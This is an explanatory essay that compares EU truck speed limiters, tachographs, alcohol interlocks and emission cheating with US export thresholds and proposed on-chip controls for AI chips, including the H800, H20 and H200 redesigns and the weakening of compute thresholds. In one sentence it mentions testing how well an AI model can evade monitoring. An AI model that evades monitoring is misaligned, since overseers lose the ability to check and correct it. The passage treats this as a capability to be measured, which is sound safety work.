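# What mandated tamper-resistant governors in vehicles teach about on-chip AI compute controls

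## What vehicle governors and on-chip controls are

A heavy truck in the European Union cannot go faster than about 90 km/h on a level road, even though its engine is powerful enough to. A device called a speed limiter holds the engine back once the truck reaches a set speed, however hard the driver presses the pedal. The driver did not choose the limiter, and the haulage firm that owns the truck cannot legally run it on the road without one.

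A data-centre server for AI contains several AI accelerators (also called AI chips), the processors that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A government may want such a server to stay in the country where the exporter sold it, or may want to keep its owner from connecting it to thousands of others for one very large training run. Governments pursue these aims mainly through export licences and checks on buyers. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that as of December 2024 no widely deployed technical means existed to stop an unauthorised user from running a chip after export. Researchers, and since 2025 some members of the US Congress, have proposed building one.

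The truck's device is a governor, or limiter, which keeps a machine below a set value whatever the operator wants. The term "on-chip control" is broader and covers functions in an AI chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) or its enclosure that limit, record or report how or where somebody uses the chip. The comparison is useful mostly because regulators, courts and engineers have spent decades specifying, certifying and policing devices that vehicle owners often did not want, while nearly everything written about on-chip controls is still a forecast.

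### The devices in vehicles

*Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1992) introduced speed limiters into European law. The requirement has applied to the heaviest new trucks and coaches since January 1994, and a 2002 amendment extended it to lighter ones. The cap is now 90 km/h for goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and 100 km/h for buses. Limiters were required because a truck needs a strong engine to climb hills, and on flat roads the same engine can take it to speeds for which its brakes and tyres are unfit.

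A tachograph is a sealed device that records speed, distance and driving time but does not limit them. Most heavy vehicles in Europe must carry one, mainly to show whether drivers have taken their rest. Under the legal definitions of the European Union (2024), it consists of a motion sensor, which supplies a signal representing speed or distance, and a vehicle unit with a processor, a memory, a clock, a printer and slots for the cards of a driver and co-driver. Digital models with a satellite connection also record the vehicle's position at the start and end of a journey and every three hours, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission says the driver's personal chip card stores at least 56 days of activity for inspectors to read.

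An alcohol interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's starter. The car will not start unless the driver's breath alcohol is below a preset level. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, that level is usually .02, a quarter of the usual US legal limit of .08. Courts typically require convicted drunk drivers to use the device as a condition of probation. The driver must take another test after starting the car, in case a sober friend gave the first breath. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) says that 34 US states require interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers, and that the devices blocked more than 336,000 attempts to drive at or above .08 in 2025.

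A vehicle's emission controls have several parts. A catalytic converter breaks down harmful gases, a particulate filter traps soot, and many diesel vehicles spray a urea solution into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Engine software written by the manufacturer controls when and how hard these parts work, and few owners know what it does.

### The controls on AI chips

Export thresholds, the only chip control here that is fully in force, are numbers in a regulation rather than devices. The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Exporters need a licence for chips whose performance exceeds the stated level, which places them in the controlled classes that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives as 3A090 and 4A090. The government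 can also relax the policy without changing any hardware. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) judged that Washington's decision to permit sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China would help Chinese firms train leading models in the short term and would not divert China from building its own chips.

Location verification means checking where a chip is. In the version that researchers discuss most, servers in known places send the chip a challenge over the internet, and the chip returns a reply signed with a cryptographic key that no other chip has. A signed statement by a device about its identity or state is called an attestation. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels more than 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the signal traveled at most 3,000 km there and back,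 so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Slow or indirect network routes lengthen the delay, which makes the limit less precise but still correct. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

Parts of this already exist. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters investigation which found that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted. These devices track the shipment and are not part of the chip. Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025, is closer to an on-chip control and is perhaps the nearest thing to a pilot. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and its data could indicate which country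 the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). No law yet requires anyone to use such a check. The Chip Security Act would, but it was still a bill in November 2026.

The remaining controls are proposals. One would cap the high-speed connections between chips. Training the largest models requires many accelerators linked this way, so the cap would restrict that training without affecting smaller jobs. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. In the second, each chip checks its neighbours' cryptographic identities and accepts only up to a set number of them, which a regulator or other trusted body could change.

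A run licence, which the technical literature calls offline licensing, would work more like a prepaid meter. A regulator issues a cryptographic key good for a certain amount of computation. The chip counts its own work, and when the allowance runs out it slows down or stops until the owner obtains another key. With workload reports, the chip would keep running and sign a record of what it did. The simplest record would show how much computation the chip did. That is relevant to rules like the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A more ambitious report would distinguish AI training from other work, and the most ambitious would prove facts about the training data or the safety tests without revealing the data or the model. O'Gara and colleagues list open research problems for all of these, and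 the last kind looks furthest from use.

Some of the technology for on-chip controls already exists. CNAS notes that Apple's iPhones use secure hardware to block unauthorised applications, that Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and that some chip firms sell operating licences that let them switch off features remotely. But CNAS warns in the same paper that commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. A government that wanted to restrict an unwilling owner would face that kind of attacker.

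### Resistance, evidence and approval

A tamper-resistant device, such as a bank vault, is built to be hard to interfere with. A tamper-evident device, such as the foil seal on a medicine bottle, may be easy to interfere with, but the interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find.

The 1992 directive on speed limiters aimed for very strong tamper resistance. Its preamble says the devices are pointless without "an adequate guarantee that no fraud is possible". Tachographs rely more on seals that provide evidence of tampering, and the value of a seal depends on careful records of who broke it. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023), a manual for inspectors, includes a standard written statement for officers who remove or break a seal, presumably so that the driver isn't suspected at the next stop.

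Tamper evidence deters tampering only if someone checks for it. Police officers and workshops can inspect trucks, but a chip in a foreign data centre may never be inspected. A designer who wants tamper evidence there has to have it sent remotely, for instance as a signed report over the internet, or else rely more on tamper resistance.

Inspections can also differ in whether they happen before sale or during use. Type approval is official certification, based on tests of samples, that a vehicle or device model needs before the manufacturer may sell it. For speed limiters the common standard is Regulation No. 89 of the United Nations (1992), which has 39 parties and has separate approvals for a limiter, a vehicle with an approved limiter installed, and a vehicle whose own systems restrict its speed. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament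 and of the Council* (2025), EU type-approval law now requires limiters that meet this standard. Type approval can establish that the sample complied on the day of the test, but checks in use, such as roadside stops and periodic workshop inspections, are needed to establish whether a particular truck still complies years later.

No law requires AI chips to have a location or licensing function, so there is no equivalent of type approval for one. BIS does check chips in use by visiting some foreign buyers. Work from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a possible starting point for a standard. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who with two colleagues had assessed ways of locating chips, from video inspections to satellite positioning. They held that an acceptable method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found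 that only physical inspections and timed signals qualified.

### Four parties, and which of them may cheat

Each of these arrangements involves a rule-maker, a manufacturer, an owner and an inspector. For the truck, EU legislators make the rules, the truck maker builds the vehicle, a haulage firm owns it, and police or transport officials stop and inspect it. The driver, often an employee, acts on the owner's side, though not always willingly. For the AI server, Congress and BIS make the rules, a company such as Nvidia designs the chip, a data-centre operator owns it, and BIS also acts as inspector. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling.

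A chip's owner is the obvious party to suspect of evading export controls. CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then shipped them to China. Moving chips to a buyer or country to which their export is not permitted is called diversion. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise stresses that such figures are very uncertain because they rest on the cases that investigators happened to discover.

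Manufacturers can cheat too, and on a larger scale than any single owner. A defeat device is hardware or software that reduces the effect of a required control in normal use. In the most notorious case, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to control their emissions properly only during official tests. A seal on the engine would not have exposed the fraud, because the owners had not tampered with anything. Similarly, a flawless type approval would not have stopped the smuggler in Malaysia, so enforcement designed to catch only owners or only manufacturers can completely miss cheating by the other group.

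### What to ask of each device

To judge or compare these devices, one has to know what each one measures, what it does with the measurement, who certifies it, who gains by defeating it, how anyone can tell it has been defeated, and what happens when it fails.

These devices usually measure a proxy for what regulators want to control. An interlock measures alcohol in the breath of whoever blows into it, who may not be the driver, and a further test after the car starts is meant to reduce that risk. An export threshold is set by a chip's rated performance, although the concern is what a buyer will do with ten thousand of them. Some devices, such as limiters and run licences, intervene directly, while others, such as tachographs and workload reports, have no effect until somebody reads the record and acts on it.

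The motives for defeating a control vary just as much. A haulier without a limiter saves time on every long trip. A diesel truck owner who disables the emission controls avoids paying for fluid and repairs, but exposes people living beside the road to more pollution. A smuggler of AI chips earns whatever a buyer with no lawful supplier will pay, which may finance far more effort to defeat a control than a haulier would think worthwhile.

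Every device breaks down sometimes, even for honest owners, and failure is the easiest of these matters to neglect. According to MADD's *Sober to Start*, an interlock connects to the starter and not to the engine, so if a driver fails a test on the road, the horn sounds or the lights flash, but the car keeps running for safety. European tachograph law distinguishes an "event", which may result from an attempt at fraud, from a "fault", which may result from a malfunction, in the definitions that legalblog.ie's *Tachographs [EU]* reproduces. Designers of chip controls will need a similar distinction. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips in a fixed group should disable themselves when they detect an unauthorised change, but they also note that hardware in large clusters fails often enough for operators to need to replace units, and replacing a chip also changes the group.

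## Choosing what to limit, and how makers design to the number

Road-safety regulators want fewer deaths, but a governor can only act on something it can measure, so a truck's limiter acts on speed. Speed is a good stand-in for harm because the energy a vehicle brings to a crash is half its mass times the square of its speed. A loaded truck of 40 tonnes at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, carries ½ × 40,000 × 25² = 12.5 million joules. At 110 km/h, which is 22% faster, it carries 18.7 million joules, about 50% more.

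Speed is an imperfect proxy for danger, since 90 km/h is far too fast on ice. But a 40-tonne truck at that speed carries the same kinetic energy today as it did in 1994, when the EU's requirement took effect, and no manufacturer can design one that carries more. A cap that made sense then therefore still works roughly as well, which is true of few other proxies.

### The laboratory and the road

Carbon dioxide from cars is a harder case. In 2009 the EU set mandatory targets for the average CO2 emissions of new cars, with penalties for manufacturers that exceeded them. For compliance, emissions are measured in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Until 2017 that pattern was the New European Driving Cycle.

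The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, for years compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers, company fleets and motoring magazines. It defined the gap as the extra CO2 emitted on the road, as a percentage of the official value. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2016) used data on about a million cars in seven countries and found that the gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. The 2019 edition (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), which had more data, put the gap at 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017, and found that it stopped growing after 2015. People who log their fuel may not be typical drivers, but the researchers assume that any resulting bias is constant and so doesn't affect the trend.

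Average emissions in official laboratory tests fell 29%, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 120 in 2015. Adding back the gap between laboratory and road emissions gives roughly 185 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015, so emissions on the road fell by only about 8%.

Much of this was legal. The old cycle lasted less than 20 minutes and averaged about 34 km/h, with gentle acceleration. It was run in a warm room with the air conditioning off. The car stood still for nearly a quarter of the time, so a system that stops the engine at a standstill saved more fuel on the test than it does for most drivers. The law also let manufacturers prepare the test car favourably, use the tolerances in the procedure, and declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the one measured. ICCT's 2014 edition found that the gap rose sharply when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests engineers were fitting each new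 generation more closely to the test.

The EU phased in a more realistic test from 2017, which narrowed the gap between official and real-world emissions. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, analysed readings from fuel meters inside about 8 million cars. For combustion-engine cars, including ordinary hybrids, the gap was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure on average, although the readings cover under a fifth of that year's cars. The official figure for plug-in hybrids assumes that people drive on electricity far more of the time than they do.

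The targets still rely on the official values, so the gap between official and real emissions weakens them. Official average emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%, nearly all of it because more people bought electric cars. Among cars with an exhaust pipe, real emissions fell by 1%.

The EU now at least measures the gap between laboratory and real-world fuel use. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the Commission must use the data to check that laboratory values stay representative, according to the European Environment Agency. The Commission also has to assess a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's figures if the gap grows. A regulator who picks a weak proxy can still manage it as long as someone separately measures what the proxy is meant to represent.

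### The arithmetic of a controlled chip

The US export rules for AI chips use a proxy measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number used. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by switching number formats. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second or twice as many 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,832 in either format.

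The first version of the rule, in October 2022, controlled a chip only if the performance figure was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because the chips in a large training run must constantly share their results, so a fast chip with slow connections spends part of its time waiting.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on connections and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistors. Without such a measure, a buyer could get around a limit on each chip by buying more small, efficient ones. Under the density limit, a chip with moderate performance stays outside the controls only if it is large for its performance, and therefore expensive to make.

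The table applies these formulas to Nvidia's specifications for four of its server chips. The silicon measures 826 mm² in the A100 and 814 mm² in the other three.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | TPP per mm² | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 |
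| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 |

The A100, which was already on sale, exceeded the 2022 performance limit by only 4% and exactly met the limit on connections, so the government presumably set both limits with that chip in mind.

### Chips made for the Chinese market

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the H800, a version of the H100 for China. It had the same TPP, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia had reduced the links between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule counted every connection, including the standard one to the rest of the server, so the H800's total was about 528. This was below the limit of 600, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. Nvidia also cut the links to 400 in the A800, the equivalent version of the A100.

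Slower links made large training runs less efficient but did not prevent them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, then among the best with public weights, on 2,048 H800s. A skilled team could work within the limit through extra engineering, as DeepSeek did by writing software to suit the slower connections.

The 2023 rewrite covered both Chinese versions. A chip now needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever its connections, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower class covered chips with either a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers of these lower-class chips could use an exception if they notified BIS first.

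Nvidia then built the H20, which CSIS describes as custom-designed for the Chinese market. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Chips with a TPP above 1,600 also had to keep their density below 3.2, so the H20 needed at least 740 mm² of silicon. It has 814 mm², which makes it as large as the H100, with 15% of the H100's processing performance.

But the new rule did not limit links or memory, and the H20 was strong in both. It had the full 900 gigabytes per second between chips, and it could read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, against 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, and its processors often sit idle until the data arrives. The H20 was poor for training but good for answering users, a use that grew in importance as companies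 began to sell models that reason at length before they reply.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off to enable AI work, she would control it the very next day. But the government did not require a licence for the H20, or for chips that matched its memory or link speeds, until April 2025, under a new president. It reversed that restriction within months, as CSIS recounts.

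### The 2026 rule for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications to export chips from the United States to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total memory bandwidth is the combined speed of the connections between a chip and its memory, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The 2023 formulas did not include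 memory bandwidth.

This time the government fitted the limits to existing chips. *BIS Reverses Course*, an analysis by the data-centre contractor Introl, calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names. The MI325X is about 1% under the limit. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, which the United States first blocked in 2022, and 6.7 times that of the H20.

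The rule also makes it harder to design another chip like the H800 to fit just under the limit. It covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, which appears to exclude a new product designed to score 20,999. Applicants must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample it picks itself and confirm the chip's performance. For each model, the number of chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

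That last condition limits the total number of chips, which the earlier thresholds ignored. A buyer can make up for a limit on each chip by using more of them. If chips in a large training run achieve 40% of their rated speed, a common assumption, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 200,000 H20s would take about the same time. Using the weaker chip makes the project more expensive, with more electricity, more buildings and more links to manage, but a rich enough buyer can still complete it. A cap on quantity limits the total directly, although half of American sales may be a very large number.

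The permitted TPP has risen from 4,800 to 21,000 in a little over three years, while Europe's trucks are still limited to 90 km/h. This is partly because the government and opinion about trade have changed, but the two rules also have different kinds of aim. The speed limiter protects against a fixed physical danger. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that its conditions are meant to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. That aim is relative, so the limit has to change whenever American chips improve. A limit built permanently into hardware would therefore suit trucks better than chips.

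### Designing to a limit and cheating

Nvidia did not cheat with the H800 or H20, though people in Washington often described the chips as loopholes or evasions. An inspector who bought an H800 in Shanghai and measured its links would have found the 400 gigabytes per second that Nvidia had declared. The Volkswagen diesels, whose software recognised the official test, would have failed an equivalent check on the road. A maker cheats when its product behaves differently in use from how it was certified. If the harm continues even though the product behaves as certified, regulators chose the wrong thing to measure.

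The CO2 figures fall between these cases. A typical 2015 car would have passed a repeat of its laboratory test, and its maker had followed the law, but the car emitted far more CO2 on the road than its official value. Many drivers reasonably felt deceived. Enforcing the old test more strictly would have done little for them, because the test itself needed to be replaced.

Cheating and lawful design to a threshold need different remedies. Inspections and fines work against cheating, but a regulator can respond to lawful design only by rewriting the rule, and manufacturers will usually move faster. Nvidia had the A800 on sale within weeks of the October 2022 rule, and BIS took a year to close the gap. Nvidia's response was predictable, because a firm will build to a threshold when the permitted market is worth billions. A rule-maker should therefore ask whether a product just under the threshold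 would be acceptable. A truck at 89 km/h clearly is, but the officials who banned the H800 a year after the original rule decided that it was not.

### Does computation still track capability?

The chip thresholds also rest on the assumption that a country or company with less computing power will have less capable AI. Rules for developers rely on this assumption more directly. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI models, sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, the same figure as in the revoked 2023 executive order.

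A developer can estimate a training run's computation by multiplying together six, the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and the number of the model's active parameters (the adjustable values it uses for each token). This estimate doesn't account for how good the training method was. For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, it gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

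Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two. By contrast, the energy of a 40-tonne truck at 90 km/h stays the same from year to year.

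In December 2026 Anthropic confirmed that the drift had reached the legal threshold. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone can miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers since June. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower figure may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

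If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. The lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. On the earlier assumptions, 3,000 H100s could do 10<sup>25</sup> operations in just over three months, and a data centre of that size is much harder to spot than one with 30,000.

One alternative is to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Loss is a closer measure of capability than a count of operations, and it reflects improvements in method. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through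 2025.

But loss is also a stand-in, and developers could design to it. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers to do more of this later training, which may carry its own safety risks. Nvidia responded similarly to the 2023 limits on processing performance and density. Its H20 chip had strong links and memory, which the rule did not limit. Anthropic proposes combining tests of the finished model's capabilities with other evidence, including how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building new systems.

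Computation is still important. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and his company's spending supports this view. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The increase shows that a company with unusually efficient methods wants far more chips than before, but not how many a single frontier model needs, since much of the spending presumably goes on serving customers.

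Better methods may also favour those who already have the most chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 at 10<sup>25</sup>. If that pattern is common, a group restricted to a small cluster cannot get the same benefit by copying the leaders' methods.

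The word "most" in Anthropic's disclosure leaves room for exceptions too. On the forum LessWrong, one user argued that the figures were bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and guessed that matching one of them with the newest methods would still take about that many. These are an outsider's estimates, but the logic is sound, because a limit has to be judged by how much computation the dangerous capabilities require, which can't be inferred from the average model.

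So limiting computation is still useful to a government that wants to slow a rival or keep a lead, since better algorithms do not remove the advantage of having more chips. But an amount of computation is a poor permanent line between safe and dangerous models. This problem affects the proposal, described by O'Gara and colleagues, to build chips into fixed groups that communicate quickly only with one another. Suppose a regulator sized a group so that it would need a year to train a worrying model. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the same group could train that model in two months a year later, and in about ten days the year after that. A limit that a trusted body could adjust after sale would stay useful for longer, but the owner would have to accept that someone else can change what the hardware can do.

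## Truck speed limiters and the mining limit on graphics cards

A truck's speed limiter works without any outside connection. It stores the set speed and uses the truck's own sensor, so nobody has to approve each journey and the limit can't be changed remotely. It also sends no alert to anyone outside the truck when it stops working. A chip can carry a self-contained limit too, and in 2021 Nvidia put one on its graphics cards to discourage cryptocurrency mining. Outsiders took about fifteen months to remove the mining limit completely, whereas truck limiters are still in use after more than thirty years.

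### From the gearbox to the engine

A sensor on a truck's gearbox sends electrical pulses as the driveshaft turns. The tachograph converts the pulses into a speed, and the limiter usually takes its reading from there, according to *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. At 8,000 pulses per kilometre, for example, 200 pulses a second means 90 km/h. The number of pulses per kilometre depends on the gearing and tyre size, so a workshop has to calibrate each truck.

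The limiter compares the measured speed with the set speed and restricts the fuel supply when the two match. In older trucks a separate unit does this, while in newer ones the engine's computer does it by limiting torque, the engine's turning force. *Council Directive 92/24/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1992), which set out the technical rules, allowed for both separate devices and systems built in by the truck's manufacturer.

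Under the same directive, the limiter may not operate the truck's main brakes, so a loaded truck can exceed its set speed on a long descent. The directive also requires that no malfunction or tampering give the engine more power than the driver requests with the accelerator.

### Set speeds, tolerances and seals

The first version of Directive 92/6/EEC, which the Council of the European Communities adopted in February 1992, capped heavy trucks at 90 km/h but required installers to set the limiter a few km/h lower, because limiters were imprecise. In the approval test, the driver starts 10 km/h below the set speed, presses the accelerator fully and holds it down for at least 30 seconds after the speed settles. The steady speed may exceed the set speed by 5% or 5 km/h, whichever is greater. For a limiter set at 85 km/h, 5% is only 4.25 km/h, so the 5 km/h margin applies and the truck may settle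 at 90 km/h.

By 2001 the European Commission thought limiters could be more accurate than the 5 km/h tolerance assumed. It proposed keeping the 85 km/h setting for devices with the full tolerance and allowing a higher setting for more precise ones. The amendment that became law in 2002 left out the separate setting and required only that trucks be unable to exceed 90 km/h. Hauliers with more accurate limiters could therefore drive slightly faster under the same cap.

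The 1992 law also applied to trucks already on the road. Owners of heavy trucks registered since 1988 had to fit limiters by 1995, or by 1996 if the trucks never left their home country. A government can enforce a retrofit on trucks because they have to come in for inspection and need its permission to use the road. It has no similar way to enforce one on AI chips that are already in a foreign data centre.

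Some vehicles are exempt, including those of the armed forces, the police and the fire service. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed also exempting electric vans between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes. These vans carry the same loads as diesel vans that need no limiter, but their batteries push them over the weight threshold. Changes in van technology have made that threshold outdated, but not the speed cap.

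Directive 92/24/EEC required that nobody be able to raise or remove the speed limit on a vehicle in use, even temporarily. Manufacturers had to demonstrate this with documents analysing how the system could fail, by accident or through tampering, and what would follow. But the analysis had to go only as far as the first failure. That is a reasonable standard for a part that wears out, but someone trying to defeat a limiter can cause more than one fault.

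The directive also required that seals, special tools or both could protect the limiter and its connections from unauthorised adjustment. A plate in the cab had to show inspectors the set speed. Only workshops or other bodies approved by national governments may install limiters. Under British law, by contrast, anyone may install a limiter, according to Transport's Friend's guide for operators, *Vehicle Road Speed Limiters (RSL)*, but in most cases an authorised sealer then has to check the installation and calibration, seal the unit and issue the plate.

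The EU repealed Directive 92/24/EEC through a 2009 regulation. It now applies UN Regulation No. 89, which also covers adjustable limiters that a driver can set to a lower speed.

Most EU countries that answered a 2013 survey checked installed limiters every year. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Romania checked them every two years, and the United Kingdom checked them whenever officials inspected a truck at the roadside.

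### The effect on speeds and accidents

That survey was part of the *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013), which Transport & Mobility Leuven wrote with three other research organisations. The European Commission had not previously evaluated the limiters quantitatively, although the law was by then two decades old.

The researchers first looked for an effect in historical data. Only the United Kingdom had long enough records of truck speeds by type of vehicle and road, and these began in 2002. The recorded speeds showed no clear change when the law extended to lighter trucks in 2005. This is weak evidence, because the records covered trucks with five axles, and nearly all of those were heavy enough to need limiters before the change.

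The researchers divided the number of fatal accidents involving heavy goods vehicles in 15 countries by the distance those vehicles drove. This rate fell so steadily from 1995 that a straight line explains 95% of the variation, with no visible break when lighter vehicles got limiters. But the figures cover all roads, while limiters matter mostly on motorways, where only about 13% of fatal accidents with heavy vehicles happen. If limiters prevented 9% of those motorway accidents, the total would fall by about 1%, which would be very hard to see in a trend that was already falling.

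The researchers therefore built a model, using speed measurements from six countries and assumptions about how fast trucks would go today without limiters. Where the legal motorway limit for trucks is 90 km/h, they assumed an average of 90 without limiters and 87 with them. They then used a published formula to estimate the effect on accidents. The study's results imply that fatal accidents vary with roughly the 3.5th power of average speed, so a 3% fall in speed cuts them by about 11% (0.967<sup>3.5</sup> ≈ 0.89). In countries where the legal limit for trucks is 80 km/h, a limiter set at 90 slows only the trucks that would otherwise exceed 90, and the model gave a 1% fall in average speed and 4% fewer fatal truck accidents.

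The table shows the results for trucks and buses together on EU motorways, followed by a test in which the researchers assumed that vehicles without limiters would go 5 km/h faster than in the main estimate.

| Accidents prevented per year | Main estimate | If speeds without limiters were 5 km/h higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 48 (9%) | 116 (21%) |
| Serious injury | 95 (4%) | 243 (11%) |
| All injury accidents | 302 (3%) | 723 (7%) |

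The study's summary rounds the first figure to about 50 deaths, though the study calculated fatal accidents. More importantly, the estimated benefit more than doubles with a small change in an assumption that nobody can check. The model also ignores tampering, because it assumes that a truck with a limiter cannot exceed the set speed. It leaves out a possible harm too. Limiters widen the speed gap between trucks and cars, which leads to more overtaking. The researchers thought this made roads less safe but couldn't quantify by how much.

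At a conference on the draft results, the International Road Transport Union reported that its members agreed limiters had not greatly affected speeds, according to CE Delft's *Minutes stakeholder conference on speed limiters* (2013). The researchers cautioned that their results did not imply a small effect, since the effect depended on what trucks would have done without limiters.

More direct evidence comes from the United States, where the government has withdrawn a proposal to make limiters compulsory and some fleets use them by choice. Transport & Mobility Leuven summarise a 2012 federal study of about 15,000 crashes in 20 fleets. Relative to fleet size or traffic, carriers without limiters had almost twice as many crashes of the kind that a limiter could prevent or make less severe. Firms that choose limiters may also hire more careful drivers, so the devices probably don't account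 for the whole difference.

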